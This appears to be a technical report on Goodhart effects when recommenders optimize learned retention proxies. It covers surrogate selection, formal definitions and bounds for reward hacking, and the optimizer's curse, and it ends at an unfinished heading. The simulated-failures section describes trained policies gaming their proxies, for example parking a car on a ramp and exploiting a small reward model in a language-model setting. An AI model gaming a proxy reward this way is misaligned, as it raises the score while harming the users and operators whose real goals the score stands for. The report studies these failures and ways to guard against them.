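# Goodhart effects when a recommender optimizes a learned retention proxy

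## How a recommender comes to be trained on predicted retention

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user of a service from a catalogue too large to browse. It might pick the next video, the songs in a playlist, or the order of posts in a feed. The companies that run these systems want users to keep coming back, but training a recommender directly on who returns and who leaves is difficult. A departure weeks later is rare, has many causes, and is only weakly linked to any single recommendation. So companies train a model to predict retention from behaviour they can observe within hours or days, and then train the recommender to raise that prediction.

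This substitution is open to a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which the link between a proxy and its goal weakens or even reverses once something optimizes the proxy. The effect has regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, all of which can arise from the same ordinary engineering process, outlined below.

### Policies, logs and rewards

A recommender's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to show each user. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, takes a state $s$, which summarizes what the system currently knows about the user, and assigns each item $a$ a probability of being recommended next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy of this kind at YouTube that chose among millions of videos. A neural network updated the state after each event in the user's history.

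For each recommendation, the *logged data* record what the system showed, whether the user clicked and how long they watched. A program can learn a board game by playing against itself, but Chen and colleagues explain that nobody had a good enough simulation of YouTube's users to train a recommender that way. The only way to learn how someone reacts to a video was to recommend it to them, so the log covers only what earlier versions of the recommender showed. This report calls the policy that produced the log the *old policy*, although at YouTube it was a mixture of several policies.

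Training also needs a *reward*, a number that scores how well a recommendation turned out. The YouTube system used REINFORCE, a long-established reinforcement-learning algorithm, to look for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a user's whole sequence of states and recommendations, and $r$ is the reward for each step. For each recommendation in the log, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed, giving later reward less weight, and shifts the policy's parameters so that recommendations with large totals become more likely. Because the old policy, $\beta$, picked the items in the log, the algorithm also weights each one by $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, so an item that the new policy would show twice as often as the old one counts double.

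A recommender optimizes whatever reward its designers specify, and for a long time they mostly specified engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like or watch time. The paper, which grew out of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, defines retention as a user-level measure of the active choice to use the platform at all, such as the number of people active each day or month. In this report, *retention* means whether, or how often, a user is still coming back weeks or months later.

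### Why retention makes a poor reward

Netflix earns its revenue from monthly subscriptions, so it depends heavily on retention, but even there retention is difficult to work with. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that only a low single-digit percentage of subscribers left each month, many of them because a payment had failed. With so few departures to prevent, raising retention by even 0.1 percentage points required a much better recommender.

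Detecting a change that small takes an enormous experiment. The usual tool is an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions of the product and compares the outcomes. Suppose about half the members in a test are still subscribing when it ends. With 2 million members on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two retention rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2{,}000{,}000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0005,$$

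or 0.05 percentage points, so a true difference of 0.1 points only just stands out from chance. Netflix's tests ran for two to six months. All of that buys a verdict on one pair of algorithms, whereas training needs a score for each individual recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt fell back on viewing time alongside cancellations, having seen that changes which raised viewing time tended strongly to raise retention too. Netflix has since moved to more elaborate proxy rewards, on the ground that optimizing retention alone is impractical, as Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, put it.

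Other platforms have met a form of the same difficulty. Many rank items by a weighted sum of predicted engagements, such as clicks and comments, and want to know which weights maximize retention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed way to find out. Each experiment has to be large and long, so experiments can cover only a small part of the possible weightings. Estimates from past behaviour are much more precise, but unobserved differences between users bias them, and that bias is hard to remove credibly. For example, people who comment a lot might have stayed even if they had commented less.

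### Google's search for a surrogate

The clearest published account of a company working around the problem comes from Google. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied the logs of an unnamed platform with billions of users. They were looking for a *surrogate*, the statistical term for an early outcome used in place of a later one to judge a treatment. The surrogate had to respond to recommendations more strongly and with less noise than retention does, and it had to be connected to retention so that optimizing the surrogate would improve retention.

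The researchers first measured how poor a training signal retention was. They divided 20 weeks of logs into ten two-week periods. They defined low-frequency users as those who visited on fewer than a set number of days per period for at least two consecutive periods, and high-frequency users as those who visited on more than some higher number of days, just as consistently. The company kept both thresholds confidential. Of 2 million users who started as low-frequency, about 2.3% (some 46,000) had become high-frequency five months later. Some made the change within a month, others after long ups and downs. When the researchers extended the window to 40 weeks, the median transition took 14 weeks and the average 15.3. A recommender trained directly on this signal would typically wait about three months for a reward, and for about 98% of these users it would receive none within five months.

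The researchers next considered candidate behaviours that could be seen in a log within weeks. Several of these required grouping items by topic, so the researchers gave each item a numerical position based on which items the same user had consumed one after the other, and grouped the positions into 10,000 clusters. They then compared the low-frequency users who became high-frequency with those who did not.

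| Candidate behaviour | How Wang and colleagues measured it | Trend among users who became high-frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Topic diversity (entropy) | How widely consumption spreads over topic clusters | Rose |
| Diversity per item | Distinct topics divided by items consumed | Fell |
| Evenness | How close the user's topics come to equal shares | Fell |
| Repeat consumption | Share of items the user had consumed before | Rose |
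| High-quality consumption | Share of items finished past a set fraction, or watched past a set time | Rose from under 20% to 46.0% |
| Persistent topics | Share of the user's topics that they return to often | Rose from 15.3% to 46.9% |
| Time between page visits | Average gap between visits to the home, search or viewing page that include a high-quality consumption | Fell, with the widest early gap between the two groups on the homepage |

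Some of these trends follow almost automatically from more frequent visits. A person who visits three times as often will engage with more topics and repeat more items, whatever brought them back. A behaviour counts as a predictor only if it appears before the visits increase, so the next step was to test for that.

### The forest and what it could predict

Wang and colleagues trained a random forest on behaviour from the first four weeks, when everyone in the sample was still a low-frequency user, to predict who would be high-frequency at the end of the five months. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a user through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap between homepage visits is under a certain number of hours, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. This one had 200 trees, each at most five questions deep.

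On users it had not trained on, the forest reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.691. The medical statistics tutorial *Survival prediction models* explains AUC as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The forest therefore ranked the future high-frequency user higher in about 69 out of 100 pairs, a respectable result for a forecast of human habits five months out. But with a base rate of 2.3%, this ranking does not settle whether most individual users will make the transition. In a group of users twice as likely as average to make it, about 95 in 100 would not.

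Part of the 0.691 AUC also reflected how much people consumed to begin with, rather than their behaviour patterns. When the researchers sorted users into six bands by the number of items they consumed in the first two weeks and fitted the forest within each band, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, only somewhat better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

The bands were meant to show what predicted the transition at every level of activity, and they did. The average time between homepage visits was the most important feature in all six. Topic entropy was among the top five features in the three least active bands, and the recent change in entropy was among the top five in the three most active. Wang and colleagues chose topic diversity and time between homepage visits as their surrogates.

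They trust the choice because they think a behaviour that stays important across different groups of users, including groups redrawn at random from the same data, is more likely to cause the transition and so more likely to work as a target. Redrawing the sample protects against flukes but not against a hidden common cause. For example, a growing interest in the service could make people both explore and return, and it would be present in every redrawn sample.

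The recipe is still in use, and a recent application gives some reason for care about diversity in particular. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Pinterest, where about 4% of barely active users moved to sustained activity and a random forest predicted the move with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. The Pinterest team measured light engagement with many categories in two ways. Ranked against the user's own history, it was associated with a later rise in activity. But it predicted less activity when the team counted actions per item shown and compared that rate with the user's recent norm. Deep engagement across categories was positively associated with later activity under both measures. Entropy of the kind Google used tends to grow with the amount a person consumes, as the Google paper notes,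 so some of its predictive power may have come from consumption volume rather than diversity.

Survey answers, like behavioural logs, can be used to build a retention proxy. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They used a model to predict the answer for users who never saw the question, and adjusted the ranking with the prediction.

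### From surrogate to reward

Google's recommender already had a reward, $R^{o}_t$, for each recommendation at time $t$. Wang and colleagues kept it and multiplied it by a factor that depended on the surrogate. For diversity the new reward was

$$R_t = R^{o}_t \cdot \exp\big[\,m\,(D(S_t) - D(S_{t-1}))\,\big], \qquad D(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$ in what the user consumed over the past two weeks, $D(S_t)$ is the entropy with the current item included, and $D(S_{t-1})$ is the entropy without it. The constant $m$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $m = 5$ worked well without much tuning.

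For example, if each video has one topic, a user who has watched five cooking videos and five football videos in two weeks has an entropy of 0.693. If the eleventh video is about astronomy, the entropy rises to 0.935 and the reward for recommending it is multiplied by about 3.3. If it is another cooking video, the entropy falls to 0.689 and the factor is 0.98. For a user who had watched a hundred videos, split evenly between the same two topics, the factor for the astronomy video would be only 1.28. The bonus is therefore largest for people who watch little, the group the company wanted to influence. If the user ignores the recommendation, the original reward is zero, so the bonus has no effect.

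The second reward was blunter:

$$R_t = R^{o}_t \cdot \big(1 + c\,\mathbf{1}[\,T_{\text{home}} < T_0\,]\big)$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the user consumes the item and then, within a time $T_0$, returns to the homepage and has another high-quality consumption. Otherwise it equals 0. The researchers tried values of 5, 10 and 20 for $c$ and found that 10 performed best. With that value, such a return multiplied the reward for the earlier recommendation by eleven.

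### What happened when users met the new policies

Wang and colleagues then ran live A/B tests of both rewards against the existing recommender. People consumed a growing number of topics under the diversity reward and visited the homepage significantly more under the homepage reward.

In the diversity experiment, two broader measures rose significantly, and the gains grew as the test went on. One was a top-line measure of users' overall enjoyment. The paper presents the other as its evidence on retention, but that measure was itself a proxy for long-term visiting frequency. The homepage experiment reports visiting frequency itself, which rose, mainly among users who had rarely visited before the test. This is better evidence, but the system was rewarded for returns to the homepage, and each return counts as a visit. None of the reported outcomes is the one the forest had learned to predict,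 which was whether a user would move from low to high visiting frequency over several months.

Still, the gains widened over time, which is the opposite of what a novelty effect would produce, and the number of satisfying consumptions rose along with homepage visits. At the optimization pressure Google applied, with a bonus added to an existing reward, the surrogates and the broader measures moved in the same direction.

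### A streaming service as a running example

Google used its forest to pick out behaviours and then wrote the rewards by hand. A company can also skip the handwritten rewards and use the fitted prediction itself as the reward. An imaginary streaming service illustrates how this works.

The service wants its members to be subscribing still after 90 days. For each past member it has three numbers from the first two weeks: hours watched $h$, likes given $l$, and distinct topics watched $k$. It also knows $y$, which is 1 if the member was still there on day 90 and 0 if not. It fits a score

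$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1 h + w_2 l + w_3 k$$

by choosing the weights that make the squared errors $(y - \hat{y})^2$ as small as possible over the whole log. This is a *learned retention proxy*: a score computed from early behaviour and fitted to past data so that it predicts retention. Say that all three weights come out positive and the fit is good. Among members with a score near 0.8, about 80% did stay, and the same holds for members the service set aside and did not use in the fitting.

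The service no longer has to wait 90 days. It can use the score as a *proxy reward*, crediting each recommendation with the amount by which it raised the member's score and training a new policy to maximize that credit. The policy will learn to show more of the titles that add hours, draw likes or open a new topic.

Every member in the log, though, got their recommendations from the old policy. Those who watched six topics in two weeks and stayed had reached those topics through that policy's recommendations and their own curiosity. The new policy will lead members to six topics by other means. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), which treats a regression of this kind as a possible reward, states that what the model learned from historical data has to carry over to later data, and that it may be important to check this. The $\pi/\beta$ weighting in the YouTube system corrects for how often each policy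 shows an item but takes the reward as given, so it does not check whether the model still holds under the new policy.

Netflix had a related problem when it tested algorithms on old data. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt observe that such tests assume members would have behaved the same way if the new algorithm had made the recommendations, and that the tests predicted live results less well than the company would have liked. The streaming service has made the same assumption about its score. The 80% describes members under the old policy, which training is meant to replace.

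## What it means for a proxy to hold under one policy and fail under another

The streaming service fitted and checked its score on members under the old policy, which helped to shape both what they watched and whether they stayed. Write $x$ for the early behaviour that goes into the score, with $y$ again recording whether the member stayed. Under a policy $\pi$, a given pair occurs with probability

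$$P_\pi(x, y) = P_\pi(x)\,P_\pi(y \mid x).$$

"The score predicts retention" describes this joint distribution when $\pi$ is the old policy, $\beta$. Both factors carry the subscript because a new policy can change both how common each pattern of behaviour is and what share of the members who show it go on to stay.

### What a new policy can change

Suppose the log contains 1,000 members who all watched six topics and have a score of 0.8, which predicts that 80% of them will stay. Of these, 800 found the topics by browsing, and 85% of them stayed. The other 200 followed recommendations, and 60% of them stayed. In total, 680 + 120 = 800 members stayed, or 80%, as predicted. A new policy, trained to raise the score, then steers another 1,000 members to six topics by recommending them. If 60% of these members stay, 1,400 of the 2,000 members across both groups have stayed, or 70%, while the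 score is still 0.8. The score fit the log correctly, but it averaged over two ways of reaching six topics, and the new policy changed their proportions.

A new policy can also produce behaviour that was rare or absent in the log. The service's score rises linearly with hours watched, so it rates a member who watches twelve hours a day above one who watches three. If almost nobody in the log watched for twelve hours, there was almost no data to show whether the linear relationship holds at that level.

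Finally, training a policy to maximize the score can favour titles the score overestimates, even among ordinary cases. Suppose two kinds of title are equally common in the log, and each adds 2 percentage points to a member's chance of staying. The score assigns 3 points to one kind and 1 to the other, so it is right on average over the log. A policy that maximizes the score will show only the first kind, so the predicted gain will be 3 points and the actual gain 2. The titles work as well as before, but the policy no longer shows the underestimated ones, whose errors offset the overestimates in the log.

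### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart encountered this sort of problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that any regularity observed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper the next year. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later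 restatement by Marilyn Strathern.

Neither version explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors.
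- In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the relationship seen earlier no longer holds.
- In *causal* Goodhart, the optimizer's own intervention changes or bypasses the causal path between proxy and goal, so that raising the proxy need not raise the goal.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

In the streaming example, the titles that get too much credit are an example of regressional Goodhart, the twelve-hour viewers are an example of extremal Goodhart, and the members steered to six topics are an example of causal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

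Manheim and Garrabrant observe that regressional and extremal effects need only selection, whereas causal effects need someone to act on the system. Both conditions hold for a recommender, because training selects among possible policies by their scores and the selected policy then acts on members by deciding what they see. One training run can therefore produce several kinds of failure at once, and a fall in retention is not enough to identify which kind caused it.

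### Defining a proxy by the old policy

The four kinds describe how a proxy can fail, but a company also needs a way to tell whether its proxy has failed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition of *reward hacking*, the reinforcement learning term for when a policy does well on its proxy reward and badly on the true one.

That informal description leaves unclear what counts as a proxy and how mediocre the results of training on a sensible proxy must be to count as a failure. For example, training a policy on the true reward multiplied by minus one would lower the true reward, but nobody would have called the negated reward a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues define both terms relative to the old policy, which they call the base policy.

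Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tilde R(s,a)$ the proxy reward. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is then $J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R(s,a)]$. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\beta,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\beta,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

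where the two $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the old policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, taken over the cases that the old policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for $\tilde R$ ends up with $J(\pi,R) < J(\beta,R)$, that is, with less true reward than the old policy earned. A proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximizes it has this result.

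For the streaming service, a case is a member's situation together with the title recommended. The proxy reward is the credit the score assigns to the recommendation. The true reward, which nobody observes directly, is how much the recommendation actually changes the member's chance of staying.

A learned score that fits the log well will usually meet the definition of a proxy, but it can still be hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the score's mean squared error under the old policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward under that policy is at least $1-\epsilon$. An error of 40% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.6.

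An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, is much stricter and counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. Nearly every proxy that is not a rescaling of the true reward fails that test. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, such a misranking doesn't show whether the trained policy does any harm. A company deciding whether to launch a new recommender needs to know about that one policy, so comparing it with the old policy is the more useful test.

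### How much the old correlation guarantees

The correlation under the old policy does give some protection, and Laidlaw and colleagues work out how much. They prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\beta,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\beta,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\beta)}\right).$$

The left side is the true improvement over the old policy, in standard deviations. The right side is a floor under it, which rises with the proxy gain and falls as the new policy moves away from the old one. The chi-squared divergence measures that movement:

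$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\beta(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The divergence is 0 if the two policies produce the same cases equally often. If the new policy keeps half of the old policy's cases, drops the rest and doubles the frequency of those it keeps, the divergence is 1. If it keeps a fifth of them and makes each five times as frequent, the divergence is 4.

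Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. Then $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$, and the guaranteed improvement is

$$\frac{1-0.8\times 1}{0.6}=+0.33 \;\text{ at divergence 1}, \qquad \frac{1-0.8\times 2}{0.6}=-1 \;\text{ at divergence 4}.$$

The proxy has risen by the same amount in both cases, but in one the service can be sure that true reward has also risen, while in the other true reward may have fallen by a full standard deviation.

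Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten this floor. With $g$ for the proxy gain in standard deviations, theirs is

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The true reward is the sum of a part that moves with the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the old policy. A proxy gain of one standard deviation raises the first part by 0.6. Any movement away from the old policy beyond what that gain required can raise or lower the remainder. At divergence 1 there is no extra movement, because one standard deviation is the largest proxy gain possible at that distance, so the true gain is exactly 0.6. At divergence 4 there is enough extra movement that the same proxy gain can come with a true change anywhere from −0.79 to +1.99.

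| Divergence from the old policy | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Floor from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| 1.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.79 |
| 99 | −11.6 | −7.3 |

Both floors reach zero at the same divergence, 1.56. A better proxy would allow more divergence, but ruling out harm at divergence 4 with the same proxy gain would require a correlation of at least 0.87.

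A policy can easily reach the last row when the catalogue is large. Suppose the old policy showed a certain title in 1% of its recommendations, whatever the situation, and the new one shows only that title. Each case involving that title becomes 100 times as frequent, and the divergence is 99. No company would launch that policy, but a milder concentration on high-scoring titles also raises the divergence.

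A negative floor means only that the log is not enough to rule out a drop in retention. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which some policy would improve both rewards, yet no policy has a floor above zero.

### Recommendations the old policy never made

The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything that the old policy had no chance of doing. If the old policy never recommended horror films to people in their first week, the correlation was computed without any such cases, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives no information about them. Liu and colleagues show that when the new policy breaks this condition, the worst true reward consistent with the correlation can be arbitrarily bad.

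A recommender that always displays its top-ranked titles leaves many such gaps in its log, since in any given situation it had no chance of showing most of the catalogue. For a title released last week, the log has a gap for every user. A policy that samples its recommendations, as YouTube's did, leaves fewer gaps, although a video with a probability of one in ten million will almost never appear in the log.

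Liu and colleagues also had no principled way to choose $r$, so they tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The streaming service is slightly better off because it eventually learns who stayed. But each member's decision follows hundreds of recommendations. The service can therefore measure how well the score predicts whether a member stays, but not how well the credit given to one recommendation matches its actual contribution.

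### Five simulated failures

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five simulated environments. In each, they built an old policy, checked that the proxy and true rewards were correlated under it, and then trained a new policy on the proxy alone. They also trained policies with a penalty for moving away from the old policy, either in the actions chosen or in the situations reached. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in each case, using the best-performing penalty. Higher is better.

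| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Old policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost of restrictions | Includes it | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Puts low insulin cost first | Patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
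| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a much larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained on the proxy alone did worse than the old policy, and the correlation broke down in the cases those policies produced. In the traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The trained policy controlled a few of the cars and parked one on the ramp leading to the highway. With nobody merging, traffic already on the highway moved quickly, so average speed rose, while the commutes of the drivers stuck on the ramp grew without end. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation was based on hardly any such cases.

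In the language-model environment, both rewards come from *reward models*, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. This setup follows experiments by Gao and colleagues.

These results show that the definition fits known failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often failure happens, because three of the environments came from an earlier collection of reward-hacking examples and the researchers tuned the training so that hacking would occur without a penalty. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a company could not do during training. A policy that stays close to the old one may also miss large improvements. In the pandemic environment, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above the best penalized result of −10.24.

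### Small changes in actions, large changes in situations

In the blood-glucose environment, penalizing differences from the old policy's actions left patients about as healthy as they were under that policy, while penalizing differences in the situations reached reduced the harm to their health by about a third. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the old policy, but the shortfall accumulates. The patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range, which seldom happened under the old policy.

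The same thing can happen to a viewer. Suppose members watch a variety of shows until a certain kind of recommendation gets them to start one very long series, after which they watch nothing else. The old policy makes that recommendation once in every 100, and the new policy makes it twice. For any single recommendation, the two policies are almost identical, with a chi-squared divergence of about 0.01. But after 100 recommendations, 63% of members under the old policy and 87% under the new one watch only the series, and the divergence between the two distributions of members' situations is about 0.23. If the series adds viewing hours and people tend to cancel when it ends, the score will rise while retention falls.

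Laidlaw and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that the weakness is general. For any standard divergence applied to actions and any penalty scale, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalized proxy but earns less true reward than the old policy. The two kinds of penalty coincide when each case is a single step, such as one prompt followed by one answer, which is why the language-model row has only one result. They differ for a recommender that deals with the same person for months, because each recommendation affects the situation in which it makes the next. The $\pi/\beta$ weight in the YouTube system is a ratio for single recommendations, so on its own it does not measure the resulting drift in situations.

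### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the new policy lifts nearly every member's score to about 0.9, and retention rises from 80% to 85%. The remaining differences between scores are so small that they are mostly noise, and the correlation between score and staying is near zero. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition this is a Goodhart effect, because the statistical relationship has collapsed. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition nothing has gone wrong, because retention is higher than under the old policy. Both descriptions are accurate, so the service should keep the new policy but should not expect further training on the same score to help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the effect weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm.

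Disappointing gains are probably more common than outright harm. In the earlier example, if the 1,000 members whom the new policy steered to six topics each had a score of 0.5 beforehand, and half of them would have stayed anyway, the score now predicts that 300 more will stay, but only 100 more do. That is an improvement, so it does not count as reward hacking, but two thirds of the predicted gain did not occur. A company that chose between projects by their proxy gains would be misled even though every launch helped.

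The correlation can also persist while retention falls. For example, the share of members scoring 0.8 who stay might drop from 80% under the old policy to 60% under the new one, where 70% of those scoring 0.9 stay. The score still ranks members correctly, so a dashboard that tracked only the correlation would show nothing unusual.

Retention can fall for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a price rise or a new competitor. The inequality $J(\pi,R) < J(\beta,R)$ compares two policies in the same environment, so comparing retention before and after a launch does not test it. If retention drops from 80% to 74% after a price rise, but a randomly chosen group still on the old policy drops to 71%, the new policy has helped. Goodhart faced a similar ambiguity, because the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could have disturbed any monetary relationship. He was struck that the measures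 chosen as targets seemed to break down more than the others.

The requirement that $r$ be positive excludes scores that never predicted retention, so a bad result from optimizing one is just a bad choice of reward. The requirement is lenient, though, since a correlation of 0.01 would pass, and the sign of $r$ may be uncertain, as it was for Pinterest's two measures of light engagement across categories.

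Overfitting is a different problem, in which a score reflects chance patterns among the members in its training data and fails on other members under the same old policy. Testing the score on members left out of training exposes this, and the streaming service's score passed that test. A score that passes can still show a Goodhart effect, because the members left out also got their recommendations from the old policy. The two problems interact, since an overfitted score has more errors for a new policy to select.

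Here $R$ stands for retention, and a proxy succeeds if raising it raises retention, whether or not retention is a good goal. If $R$ stood for how much members benefit from the service, retention would itself be a proxy, with its own Goodhart effects. For example, a service could keep more subscribers by making the cancel button hard to find, and a score that correctly predicted the increase would have succeeded as a retention proxy.

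## Regressional Goodhart, when the policy selects prediction errors

In the earlier example, the streaming service's score gave some titles 3 points for a true effect of 2, and the policy that maximized the score showed only those titles. A policy also tends to select overestimated titles when the errors are random and favour no particular kind of title. A title can reach the top of a long list because it raises retention a lot or because its error happens to be large and positive, and usually both contribute.

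### How much of a high score is real

Let $v$ be a title's true effect on a member's chance of staying, $e$ the error in its score, and $u = v + e$ the score. Assume that $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true effect of a title with score $u$ is then $u$ times the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(v,u)/\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Since $e$ is unrelated to $v$, the covariance of $v$ with $u$ is just the variance of $v$, so

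$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Suppose the service scores each title by how far retention among its viewers exceeds the usual 80%. If 400 members watched the title, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope from regressing true effects on scores is $1/(1+4)$, or one fifth.

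Now the service picks the best of 100 such titles. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ points, and the largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 5.6 points. A fifth of it, about 1.1 points, is true effect, and the other 4.5 points are error.

| Titles compared | Predicted gain of the winner (points) | Actual gain (points) |
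|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.72 |

### A smaller gain, but still a gain

The slope is always positive, so a title with a higher score also has a higher expected true effect. If the service knows only the scores, it can't do better on average than picking the top-scoring title. That title gains 1.1 points on average, compared with zero for a random pick and 2.5 for the title the service would pick if it knew the true effects. Comparing more titles widens the shortfall but also raises the actual gain. About one in nine top-scoring titles still has a true effect below zero.

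Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two questions about the winner of an experiment: how far its estimate exceeds its true value, and how much the company loses if another option was truly better. They call this loss regret. In their simulations, correcting for overestimation often improved the forecast, but to keep regret low they recommend choosing the option with the highest raw estimate, unless the options are equally good and the choice doesn't matter.

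The disappointment becomes a loss in two situations. The first is when the new policy costs more to run than its actual gain is worth. If the added cost equals the value of 2 points of retention, a predicted gain of 5.6 points justifies the policy, but an actual gain of 1.1 does not. The second is when the candidates are worse on average than the old policy. Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to a well-optimized version to make no difference, but if the candidates are harmful on average, even the highest-scoring one can reduce retention. Suppose their true effects average −1.5 points relative to the old policy. The formula then applies to distances from that average, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a predicted gain of 4.1 points and an actual change of −0.4, which is better than the average candidate but worse than the old policy.

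### Unbiased estimates and the optimizer's curse

The 4.5 points of error appear even though each title's score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it does not depend on normal distributions. It requires only that the estimates be *unbiased*, meaning that estimates of an option average out to its true value. The option with the highest estimate will then, on average, be worth less than its estimate.

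Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because no true value exceeds $v_j$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $\hat v_i$. The last expression is the error for one fixed option, and that error averages zero. The error for the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

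Smith and Winkler found an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three equally good options, and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best one then tends to be chosen on its merits. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original simulation, which had understated the disappointment in such cases. With three options one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first published, although the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

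Prediction errors matter less when options share them. If the score overrates every thriller by the same amount, that error can't affect which thriller ranks first. A recommender's scores for similar titles tend to share errors, so 10,000 titles may behave like a much smaller number of independent candidates.

### Why a calibrated score is not fooled

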